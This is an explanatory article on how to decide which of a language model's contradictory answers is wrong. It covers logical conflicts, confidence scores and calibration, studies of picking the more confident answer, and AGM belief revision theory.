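# Deciding which of several contradictory model answers is wrong

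## Why does a contradiction not show which answer is wrong?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer one question without regard to how they answered another, so their answers can contradict each other. When a model's answers to related questions cannot all be true, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one. Anyone who knows the correct answers can tell. Deciding without knowing them, or "label-free", requires some other source of information.

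Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, give a small case. Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, answers yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and yes when asked whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. Take the second answer to mean that every bird has feet. Three statements allow eight ways to hand out true and false:

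| A sparrow is a bird | Every bird has feet | A sparrow has feet | Macaw's answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | none (impossible) |
| true | true | true | third |
| true | false | false | second |
| false | true | false | first |
| true | false | true | second and third |
| false | true | true | first and third |
| false | false | false | first and second |
| false | false | true | all three |

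Logic alone rules out only the top row, which contains Macaw's answers, and the other seven rows remain possible. Anyone who has seen a sparrow will pick the second row by using what they know about sparrows. Two other trios of answers have exactly the same form. In "A penguin is a bird, every bird can fly, a penguin cannot fly", the second answer is wrong. In "A bat is a bird, every bird has feathers, a bat has no feathers", the first is wrong. Somebody who saw only the form (X is a Y, every Y has Z, X lacks Z) could not tell these cases from the sparrow case.

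Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, considers the general case of several answerers who take the same test. If two of them disagree, they cannot both have a perfect score. If they agree, no pair of scores can be ruled out, since they may both be right or both be wrong. Consistency alone gives no reason to favour one answerer or one answer over another.

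### The terms, applied to the sparrow

A *belief* is a statement together with the verdict, true or false, that a model gives when asked about it. For example, one of Macaw's three beliefs is "a sparrow has feet" with the verdict false. The term implies nothing about the model's inner state. *Confidence* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model holds an answer. Some systems get it from the probabilities the model assigns to its output words, some ask the model to state it, and others count how often the same answer appears in repeated samples.

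A *constraint* is a logical link between statements, often with a weight for how firmly it holds. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that stores Macaw's answers and revises those that clash. For example, the rule that if X is a dog, X has a tail has a weight of 0.8, so a set of answers that breaks it incurs a penalty of 0.8. It matters a good deal which statements are treated as beliefs and which as constraints. If "every bird has feet" is a fixed constraint, only two of Macaw's answers can be wrong, and three of four true/false assignments remain possible instead of seven of eight. Fixing that rule is harmless, but fixing "every bird can fly" would lead the system to reject a correct answer.

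Where nobody has written constraints down, an *entailment model*, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, can estimate them. It classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Mitchell and colleagues use one to compare answers two at a time. No two of the three sparrow answers contradict each other by themselves, so an entailment model that marks "a sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow has no feet" as a contradiction is adding the missing premise from what it learned in training. Entailment models also predict contradictions where there are none. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) compares a model's predictions on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, when the evidence comes from the right Wikipedia page and when it comes from other, probably irrelevant pages. With the other pages, the model predicted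 contradiction much more often than entailment, even for true claims.

A *minimal conflict* is a set of beliefs that cannot all be true, but could be if any one were removed. Jabbour, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *On the Measure of the Conflicts*, give the equivalent definition for logical formulas, which is an inconsistent set whose smaller subsets are all consistent. Macaw's three beliefs form a minimal conflict. If Macaw had also answered that a sparrow can sing, that belief would not be part of the conflict, because the other three would still contradict each other without it.

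A *repair* is a choice of beliefs to reverse or withdraw so that the rest are consistent. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) uses the word for a procedure that checks a model's commitments across related questions with a solver and uses counterexamples to guide the revision. Withdrawing a belief never creates a new conflict, but reversing it can, because the opposite belief may contradict another of the model's answers.

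### When both answers are wrong

Two statements are *contradictory* if exactly one of them is true, like "a sparrow has feet" and "it is not the case that a sparrow has feet". They are *mutually exclusive* if they cannot both be true but can both be false. Philosophers call such pairs contraries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives the example of a dog that cannot be both black and white but may be neither.

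When a model accepts both statements in a contradictory pair, exactly one of them is wrong, and a random guess would identify it half the time. But two answers that are only mutually exclusive can both be wrong. Suppose a model identifies the bird in a photograph as a sparrow in one answer and as a finch in another. If the bird is actually a robin, choosing either answer would be a mistake.

Much of the literature uses "contradiction" for both. *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules* (2023) defines it as a mismatch in which two statements cannot possibly both be true, which covers the sparrow and the finch. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, lists mutually exclusive final conclusions as one form of logical contradiction. Its example is a response that first identifies an artifact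 as a bronze *zun* and later as a bronze *ding* (two types of Chinese vessel), though the artifact could be neither.

### What a contradiction does prove

Every minimal conflict contains at least one error, so a repair has to remove at least one belief from each minimal conflict. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) states this result for formal knowledge bases. If there are several minimal conflicts and no two of them share a belief, each contains a different error, so there are at least as many errors as there are such conflicts. Jabbour and colleagues prove a version of this lower bound.

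The bound can be lower than the actual number of wrong answers. If the model calls the bird in the photograph a sparrow, a finch and a robin in three separate answers, each pair of answers is a minimal conflict. Any two of these conflicts share an answer, so the bound is only one, but at least two of the answers are wrong, and perhaps all three.

All of this assumes that the constraint has no exceptions. "A penguin is a bird" and "a penguin cannot fly" together violate the constraint that birds fly, yet both are correct. When a constraint has exceptions, violating it is a reason to suspect an error but doesn't prove one.

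How much a contradiction count misses shows in recent data. Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *LGMT*, gave six models 3,091 pairs of reasoning problems, the second of each pair a logically equivalent rewriting of the first. The models had to decide whether a conclusion was True, False or Unknown given some premises. The share of pairs with differing answers ran from 20.84% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.44% for DeepSeek Reasoner, and finding these pairs took no answer key. For GPT-5.2 the share was 26.76%, or about 827 pairs, which proves at least 827 wrong answers. (GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are no longer their makers' newest models.)

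Zhou and colleagues also had the answer key, and their accuracy figures imply that GPT-5.2 gave between 1,840 and 2,160 wrong answers. Most of the gap between that total and the number of contradictions comes from pairs in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. These made up about 16% of all pairs, and comparing the two answers could not have exposed them. Trusting the answer to the original wording over the answer to the rewritten one doesn't help much either. Where the two differed, the answer to the original problem was correct in about 62% of cases for GPT-5.2 and about 51% for Llama 3.3 70B. When it was wrong, the other answer could be wrong too, because there were three possible answers.

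### What could break the tie

Five kinds of extra information recur in attempts to place the blame:

- The model may hold one of the conflicting answers with less confidence than the others.
- Further related answers may take sides, as "a sparrow hops along the ground" would in favour of feet.
- A ranking of beliefs by how costly they are to give up may protect, say, general rules over particular facts.
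- A record of what each belief rests on may show that one of them depends on an answer that has since turned out to be wrong.
- Asking again may bring a different answer, as when Macaw first credited swallows with gills and then, with its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish placed before the question, denied it.

Any of these can mislead. They are hardly worth the trouble for the sparrow, which one can go and look at, but they matter when nobody can check the answer that way. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) examined Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. Rotating or mirroring a board does not change who is winning if there are no pawns and no castling, so the engine should give all such versions of a position the same value on its scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Among 200,000 positions,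 the valuations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or roughly 180 positions. A beginner can see that at least one of two such valuations must be badly off, but no human player can reliably judge which, because the engine evaluates positions better than people do.

Fluri and colleagues make the same observation about forecasts. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament but a smaller chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is bad, but nobody can know in advance which. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that using a second model to decide doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to evaluate that model's judgment.

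### Measuring accuracy and consistency

Researchers test a repair on questions whose answers they know, comparing scores before and after. Two measures are common in work that followed *BeliefBank*.

*F1* measures accuracy where true statements are rare. Precision *P* is the share of the statements the model marked true that really are true, recall *R* is the share of the true statements that it marked true, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

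$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Kassner and colleagues chose F1 because their test contained far more false statements than true ones. If 20 of 100 statements are true, a model that answers "false" every time gets 80% right, but its F1 is 0. Macaw instead answered "true" too often. It accepted nearly all the true statements, but also many false ones, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. Its recall was about 98% and its precision about 54%, for an F1 of roughly 0.70. Wrongly answering "no" to whether a sparrow has feet is the rarer kind of mistake.

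The *consistency score* is the share of applicable if-then constraints that a set of beliefs satisfies. A constraint is applicable when the model accepts its "if" part, and violated when the model then rejects its "then" part:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{violated constraints}}{\text{applicable constraints}}$$

Suppose a model answers that a sparrow is a bird, has wings, lays eggs and is an animal, that it is not a fish, and that it has no feet. Five constraints are at hand: birds have feet, birds have wings, birds are not fish, fish are not birds, and whatever lays eggs is an animal. (Kassner and colleagues likewise write each mutual exclusion as two rules.) The rule about fish does not apply, because the model denies that a sparrow is a fish. Of the four that apply, the model violates one, so its score is 0.75. Two different repairs then give the following:

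| | Constraints satisfied | Consistency | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0.89 |
| Reverse "has no feet" | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.00 |
| Reverse "is a bird" | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 3/3 | 3/5 | 0.75 |

Both repairs reach perfect consistency, but one discards a correct answer. Denying that a sparrow is a bird makes most of the rules inapplicable, and a model that denied everything would break no rules of this kind. Kassner and colleagues therefore added weaker backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or ...", which penalize blanket denial.

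Other work uses "consistency" differently. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests several models on 350 questions, each in five wordings, and counts a family of five as consistent only if all five answers are correct. GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3% on that measure, although it answered 98.9% of the questions correctly in their original wording. A model that gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings would fail this test but could still have a perfect consistency score as defined above.

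## Is the more confident of two conflicting answers usually correct?

Choosing the more confident of a model's two conflicting answers beats a coin toss on average, though often only slightly. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same question and found that the right one had higher confidence in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on how confidence was measured. For some models and some kinds of question, choosing the more confident answer does worse than a coin toss.

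### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. For a yes/no question, one can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For a longer answer, Taubenfeld and colleagues take the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score low just for being long. But *token probability* also reflects factors unrelated to truth. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that five models assigned higher probabilities to digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than to ordinary words, and to the later pieces of a word than to its first piece (after "spar", "row" is easy to predict).

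*Stated confidence* is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is, say from 0 to 100. Any chatbot can be asked for this number, but it may hardly vary. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 gave an average confidence of 88 with a standard deviation of about 5, so its confidence was almost no guide to whether any particular answer was right. The wording of the request also affects the number. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt format with named options lowered stated confidence by about 3 points.

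A hybrid method called P(True) prompts the model to rate its own answer 0 or 1 and uses the probability of the token "1" as the confidence.

The remaining source is *frequency over samples*. If you ask the same question ten times and eight of the answers are "yes", the confidence in "yes" is 0.8. This measure fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a measurement by Ding (2026) in which more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer that was wrong 48% of the time. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The 48% is a rough figure because Ding's data came from runs that members of a graduate course submitted without logging the exact model version.

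### Why good calibration is not enough

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. A model can become more accurate even as its calibration gets worse. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) combined a small classifier's probabilities for broad and narrow categories. On one dataset, its accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points while its average calibration error grew from 0.046 to 0.124.

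Confidence scores can settle a conflict between two answers only if the correct one gets the higher score. Taubenfeld and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that a calibrated model can fail at this completely. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions but only 5% of the time on hard ones, and its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy ones and 0.05 on the hard ones. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it gives two different answers to the same question, both have the same confidence, so the scores can't be used to choose between them.

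The usual measure of ranking is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect score is 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence.

AUROC depends heavily on which answers are compared. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten have a confidence score of 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question.

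A model's confidence can distinguish correct from wrong answers well overall and still favor the wrong answer whenever two answers conflict. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, each asked in two wordings. On 90 of them, it gives the correct answer both times with confidence 0.9. On the other ten, it contradicts itself, with confidence 0.8 in the wrong answer and 0.6 in the right one. The AUROC over all 200 answers is about 0.95, but trusting the more confident answer fails in all ten conflicts. The AUROC is high because 180 of the 190 correct answers come from questions without a conflict.

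Contradictions occur where something pulls a model toward two different answers, so they are not a random sample of its answers. Whatever causes them may also make the model confidently wrong. This selection effect is the main reason to distrust averages here. The study of medical reasoning found a good AUROC for stated confidence, about 0.87, but that figure covers answers across a whole set of cases and doesn't show how well confidence works when two answers conflict.

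### Sharing out the blame

Suppose the confidences can be taken at face value. Let one answer have reliability 0.8 and another 0.6, meaning that answers like them are right that often, and let their errors be independent. The chance that only the first is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The chance that only the second is right is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A conflict rules out the case in which both are right, and dividing by the total of the remaining cases gives:

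| | First is right | Second is right | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory (exactly one is true) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Mutually exclusive (both may be false) | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

With less reliable answers, the most likely possibility can be that neither is correct. If a model answers "sparrow" with reliability 0.3 and "finch" with reliability 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.26 for the sparrow, 0.15 for the finch and 0.60 for some other bird, so the more confident answer is more likely to be correct than the other but still probably wrong.

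For three answers that cannot all be right, with reliabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the probability that answer $i$ is wrong is

$$P(i \text{ is wrong} \mid \text{not all are right}) = \frac{1-p_i}{1-p_1p_2p_3}$$

The numerator is the chance that answer $i$ is wrong, because if it is wrong, not all three can be right. With reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the blame values are 0.18, 0.35 and 0.70. They add up to more than 1 because several answers can be wrong at once, and the chance that at least two are wrong is about 22%.

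The formula can only be as good as the reliabilities it uses. With those three numbers, it correctly rejects the third of Macaw's beliefs that a sparrow is a bird, that every bird has feet and that a sparrow has no feet. With the same numbers, it also rejects the third statement in "a penguin is a bird, every bird can fly, a penguin cannot fly", although the false one is the second.

Independence is the less worrying assumption, at least for contradictory pairs. If the first answer is right in 80% of such pairs and the second in 60%, then only the first is right 20 percentage points more often than only the second, however the errors are correlated. The first is therefore right in at least two thirds of the conflicts. The ranking can reverse only if the reliabilities are wrong for the kind of pair at hand, which the selection effect can cause.

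### How often the more confident answer wins

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the ranking directly. They sampled 30 responses to each question from nine models of 2024 (from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families), on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning puzzles. Then they took every pair consisting of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, and counted how often the correct one had the higher confidence. They call this share *within-question discrimination*. The averages are below, next to a calibration error for which lower is better:

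| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Correct response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates its response 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Model rates its response from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Token probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The best-calibrated source is the worst at picking the right response. Ties may explain some of this, since the published formula gives no credit for them and a score that can only be 0 or 1 produces many. Evenly split questions also count the most, because a question with 15 correct and 15 incorrect responses produces 225 pairs, while one with a single incorrect response out of 30 produces 29. That weighting seems about right for deciding conflicts, because evenly split questions need the most help.

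For Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems, the larger the gap in confidence, the more often the correct response was the more confident one. One cautious rule is therefore to accept the more confident answer only when the gap is large, and to leave other conflicts unresolved.

Even a small advantage for the more confident answer can add up over many samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted each sampled answer's vote by its confidence score. With P(True) as the score, ten weighted samples did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones on average, though accuracy improved by only about 1% for an equal number of samples. They used a tenth of the data to tune how strongly the vote favours high scores, so the method still needs some labelled data.

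To see what the confidence scores reflect, two doctoral students read 90 responses without seeing the confidence or the correct answer, and noted any flaw in the reasoning that made them doubt the response. They found flaws in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. Skipped calculations and final answers that weren't among the options were associated with low confidence, but wavering between several options was not.

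### Reasoning models

The models in that test are old. Newer ones usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which seems to make token probability a less reliable guide to correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did in all the non-reasoning models, but not consistently in the reasoning models. This may be because the reasoning has already settled on an answer by the time the model writes it down, so the answer's token probability is close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

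Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, using four confidence scores computed from token probabilities. For every model, all four scores were better at identifying which questions the model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. On the second task, all four scores were close to chance for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and two of the four were near or below chance for three of the other models. Scoring only the end of a response, such as the final answer, helped because the information about correctness was concentrated there.

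Althoubi's result is more discouraging. He tested two sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning on and off, and several other models on 1,171 problems, with eight samples per problem. He tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote matched the majority 98.5% of the time and was right in 56.3% of the cases where they differed. In the smaller Qwen3 model, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

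This does not necessarily contradict Taubenfeld and colleagues. Their gains were small, their models were different, and a weighted vote is a crude test of whether confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues point out that if four of five responses share a wrong answer and have weight 1 each, the wrong answer beats a correct response with weight 2, even though the ranking is perfect. With only two conflicting answers there is no majority to overcome, so confidence could help choose between them even where a weighted vote shows no gain.

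Reasoning also makes an answer's frequency a less reliable sign that it is correct. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match, and the rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten of his comparisons. For the smaller Qwen3 on a standard set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. With reasoning on, wrong answers tend to concentrate on one answer instead of scattering over many, so they are less likely to lose a vote.

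How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can vary greatly by model and task. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) plots the confidence of right and wrong responses for three pairs of model and benchmark. The two were well separated for a small DeepSeek reasoning model on school mathematics, but nearly overlapped for Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA. Qwen2.5-Math was on average more confident when wrong on a set of simple arithmetic problems. Confidence was also a poor guide for stronger models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong, and Claude Fable 5 stated only slightly higher confidence when it was right (a correlation of 0.12). These results come from one narrow task, on which it is probably hard for models to judge their own answers.

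These studies mostly measure either rival answers to one question or answers to unrelated questions, whereas the sparrow conflict involves two closely related questions, "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a sparrow have feet?" One may be much easier for the model, which would make comparing confidence more informative than the within-question figures suggest. But whatever confuses the model about one may also affect the other. The 62% is therefore a rough guide for such conflicts, and there is no strong reason to expect much better.

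### When most people are wrong

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) studied the same rule in humans. Koriat had people choose between two options and state their confidence. He then paired their responses afterward, with no discussion between them, and took the more confident person's answer for each item. Before comparing the confidence ratings, he adjusted them so that generally confident people had no advantage.

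In a task of spotting the odd one out in a visual display, the more confident of two people's answers was right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the more accurate member of each pair. Koriat then used comparisons of lines and shapes that included many deceptive items. On items that most participants got right, the more confident answer was correct 85.9% of the time and the more accurate member's answer 82.5%. On items that most got wrong, the more confident answer was correct 19.9% of the time, the more accurate member's 26.6%, and the less confident answer 31.9%. In Koriat's example, the more confident person is probably right when two people disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong when they disagree about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney.

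His explanation is that people draw a handful of cues from a shared pool, go with the majority, and feel confident in proportion to how one-sided the cues were. Suppose someone draws five cues about the same question on two occasions. The first time, all five favour answer A. The second time, three favour B and two favour A. If each cue has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, the combined odds in favour of A are (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, so A is right with probability 0.84. If each cue has only a 40% chance, A is right with probability 0.16, but the person feels just as confident on each occasion as they would with the better cues.

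Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their confidence may also follow what is commonly said. This is an analogy, though, and the human data don't show that it holds for models.

One person giving conflicting answers is a closer analogy to a model contradicting itself than two people disagreeing. Koriat gave participants the same comparisons twice, a week apart. Taking the more confident of each person's two answers raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5% on the items most people got right. It lowered accuracy from 25.0% to 24.1% on the others, though that drop was small enough to be chance. These effects are smaller than those of choosing between two people's answers because one person's two answers are much less independent.

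Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, tested the rule of choosing the more confident answer on doctors who had judged the same images twice, months apart. Radiologists changed their verdict on about one mammogram in five, and the rate for lower-spine X-rays was about one in eight. When a doctor's two verdicts conflicted, the more confident one was right more often than one picked at random. The rule helped on cases that most doctors got right, and the study did not find the harm that theory predicts on the other cases.

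All the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so "nothing suspicious" was the correct verdict in every conflict. Always believing the negative verdict would have settled every conflict correctly, and no rule based on confidence could do better. The spine images don't have this problem, but only 13 doctors judged them.

### Misleading labels

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) describes an experiment that deliberately made small classifiers more confident in wrong answers than in correct ones. These models return a probability for each of several options instead of writing text. Every option has a short label and a written definition. In the misleading condition, each option kept its correct definition but carried another option's label, as if "negative" stood next to the definition of a positive film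 review.

One model, LAYA-TD, mostly followed the labels, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 14%. The AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.24, so a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about three times out of four. Its average confidence fell only from 0.40 to 0.34, which would have given a user watching it little warning. VON, a model that never receives the labels, had an AUROC of 0.81 in both conditions.

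Azizi and colleagues concede that a request with clashing labels and definitions could be considered under-specified. The models are also classifiers with at most about 400 million parameters, far smaller than current chatbots, and the AUROC compares answers to different questions. The result is still useful because its cause is known. The label influenced the model's answer, and the confidence measured the strength of that influence. As with Koriat's cues, high confidence is therefore evidence that the answer is right if the label is good, but wrong if the label is bad.

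The same work contains a tie-break that did succeed. On a test in which only the definitions contained the rule to apply, LAYA-TD answered each question once with meaningful labels and once with the options called A and B. The two answers differed on 19% of the items. There were only two options, so one of the answers had to be right, and about 90% of the time it was the one given under A and B. Choosing that answer settled these conflicts far better than confidence does in any of the tests above, but it requires knowing beforehand which wording to trust. On ordinary classification tasks, where the names of the options are informative, using letters instead lowered accuracy from 85% to 80%.

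### The habit of answering "yes"

A bias toward answering "yes", like Macaw's, raises a model's confidence in every "yes" and lowers its confidence in every "no". Suppose the bias multiplies the odds of "yes" by four. On a question where the model has no evidence either way, and so starts at even odds, it would answer "yes" with confidence 0.8. If the evidence on another question favours "no" by four to one, the bias would cancel that evidence and leave the model at 0.5. If these two answers conflict, choosing the more confident one would keep the "yes" that has no evidence behind it and reject the "no" that the evidence supports.

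This habit does no harm in the sparrow example, where the single "no" among Macaw's three answers was wrong. But in the penguin example the single "no" is correct, and the habit makes it the first answer to be discarded.

When both conflicting answers are "yes", as with the sparrow and the finch in the photograph, the habit raises both confidences without changing their order, but it lowers the apparent chance that both answers are wrong. If the reported confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, removing the factor of four from the odds reduces them to 0.50 and 0.27. The probability that neither answer is right then rises from 0.15 to 0.42, the same as the probability that the first answer is right.

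Asking a model the opposite question may not reveal which answer is wrong. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, LAYA-TD gave almost the same probability of "yes" as before, and so contradicted itself on 98% of the items. The two conflicting answers had almost the same confidence, so confidence could not be used to choose between them. Choosing the answer to the original question would have been right about 64% of the time.

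Azizi and colleagues tried to measure the habit and remove it. They sent each question with an empty input, took the resulting probabilities as the model's bias, and divided them out of its real answers. On the test with the rule in the definitions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 79% to 86% under the ordinary labels. It lowered VON's accuracy from 85% to 50%, which is chance level, because the empty request still contained the definitions and the correction removed what VON had learned from them. The same could happen with beliefs about animals. If a model is asked whether a "blick" has feet, a high probability of "yes" may come from the habit or from the sound guess that a blick is an animal and most animals have feet.

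## Which belief should go, according to the theory of belief revision?

The theory of belief revision limits how a set of beliefs may change, but it does not by itself pick out the wrong one. For that it needs a ranking of the beliefs, which someone has to supply. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, set out the standard version, known as AGM after their initials. It has three operations:

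- *Expansion* adds a statement and removes nothing, even if the result is contradictory.
- *Contraction* removes a statement, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it.
- *Revision* adds a statement and removes whatever stands in the way of consistency.

Revision reduces to the other two. To accept that a sparrow has no feet, first stop believing that it has feet, then add the new statement. This is the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi. With $K$ for the set of beliefs, $*$ for revision, $\div$ for contraction and $\neg p$ for "not $p$", it reads

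$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The hard choices therefore all fall in the contraction step.

AGM states its requirements as postulates. *Success* requires the new statement to be among the beliefs after a revision. *Consistency* requires the result to contain no contradiction, unless the new statement contradicts itself. Several other postulates express the idea of *minimal change*. For example, if the new statement conflicts with none of the existing beliefs, all of them are kept. *Recovery*, a postulate for contraction, requires that if you remove a statement and then put it back, you regain every belief you lost.

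### Giving up one belief

Suppose someone believes *a*, "a sparrow is a bird", *a implies b*, "if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet", and the consequence *b*, "a sparrow has feet". They now have to give up *b*. Deleting *b* alone is not enough, because the other two beliefs still imply it. A *remainder* is a set of the original beliefs that does not imply *b*, but would if any removed belief were put back. This example has two remainders, one keeping *a* and the other keeping *a implies b*. They are equally large, so minimal change does not favour either.

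Listing the possible cases leads to the same result. The original beliefs leave only one case open, a bird with feet. To stop believing in the feet is to admit at least one case without them:

| Case newly admitted | "A sparrow is a bird" | "If it is a bird, it has feet" |
|---|---|---|
| A bird without feet | kept | given up |
| Not a bird, and without feet | given up | kept |
| Both | given up | given up |

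The postulates allow all three rows. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction satisfies the basic postulates exactly when it keeps the beliefs shared by every remainder in some selection, which can include one remainder or both. Aravanis (2025) says in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that the revision postulates likewise allow a range of results, and that choosing among them requires something from outside logic.

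Recovery has an odd effect in the middle row. AGM assumes that a set of beliefs contains all its logical consequences, so anyone who believes that a sparrow is a bird also believes "if a sparrow has feet, it is a bird". Under Recovery, that conditional survives the contraction. Restoring the belief that a sparrow has feet therefore also restores the belief that it is a bird, whatever the reason for dropping that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a more striking case. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source later tells the reader that she had a child. Under Recovery, the reader must then believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

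### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed ordering beliefs by *entrenchment* and giving up the least entrenched first. One condition on the ordering, *dominance*, requires that if one statement implies another, the implied statement is at least as entrenched. Another, *conjunctiveness*, requires that "*p* and *q*" is at least as entrenched as one of its parts. Together they make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.

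To give up *b*, the rule is to keep a belief *q* only if "*b* or *q*" is more entrenched than *b*. For the sparrow, this comes down to comparing two statements:

- "It is a bird or it has feet", which decides whether *a* stays.
- "If it is a bird, it has feet", which decides whether *a implies b* stays.

Together these two statements are equivalent to *b*, "a sparrow has feet", so *b* is as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two. A statement can therefore rank above *b* only if it outranks the other. If the conditional ranks higher, it stays and "a sparrow is a bird" goes. If "a sparrow is a bird or has feet" ranks higher, the conditional goes. If they tie, both beliefs go.

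Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their explanatory power, which generally means keeping laws of nature in preference to single facts. Suppose that every general rule outranks every statement about a particular animal. Someone who believes that bats are birds and then learns that bats have no feathers would correctly give up "a bat is a bird" and keep "every bird has feathers". But someone who learns that penguins cannot fly would wrongly give up "a penguin is a bird" to keep "every bird can fly", a rule that is useful for explaining things but false.

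AGM takes the ordering as given. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of how to implement belief change, lists this among the obstacles to using the theory in practice, because AGM offers little guidance on how to get an ordering from users, data or experts. The postulates also cannot show that an ordering is wrong, since each row of the table above follows from some ordering that meets all of Gärdenfors's conditions.

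### The latest answer has no priority

The success postulate gives priority to whichever belief arrives last. If an AGM procedure receives Macaw's three answers in the order "a sparrow is a bird", "every bird has feet", "a sparrow has no feet", it will keep the false answer about feet and reject one of the two true ones. If the false answer comes first, the procedure may reject it instead. Macaw answered each question separately, so the order reflects only how somebody arranged the questions.

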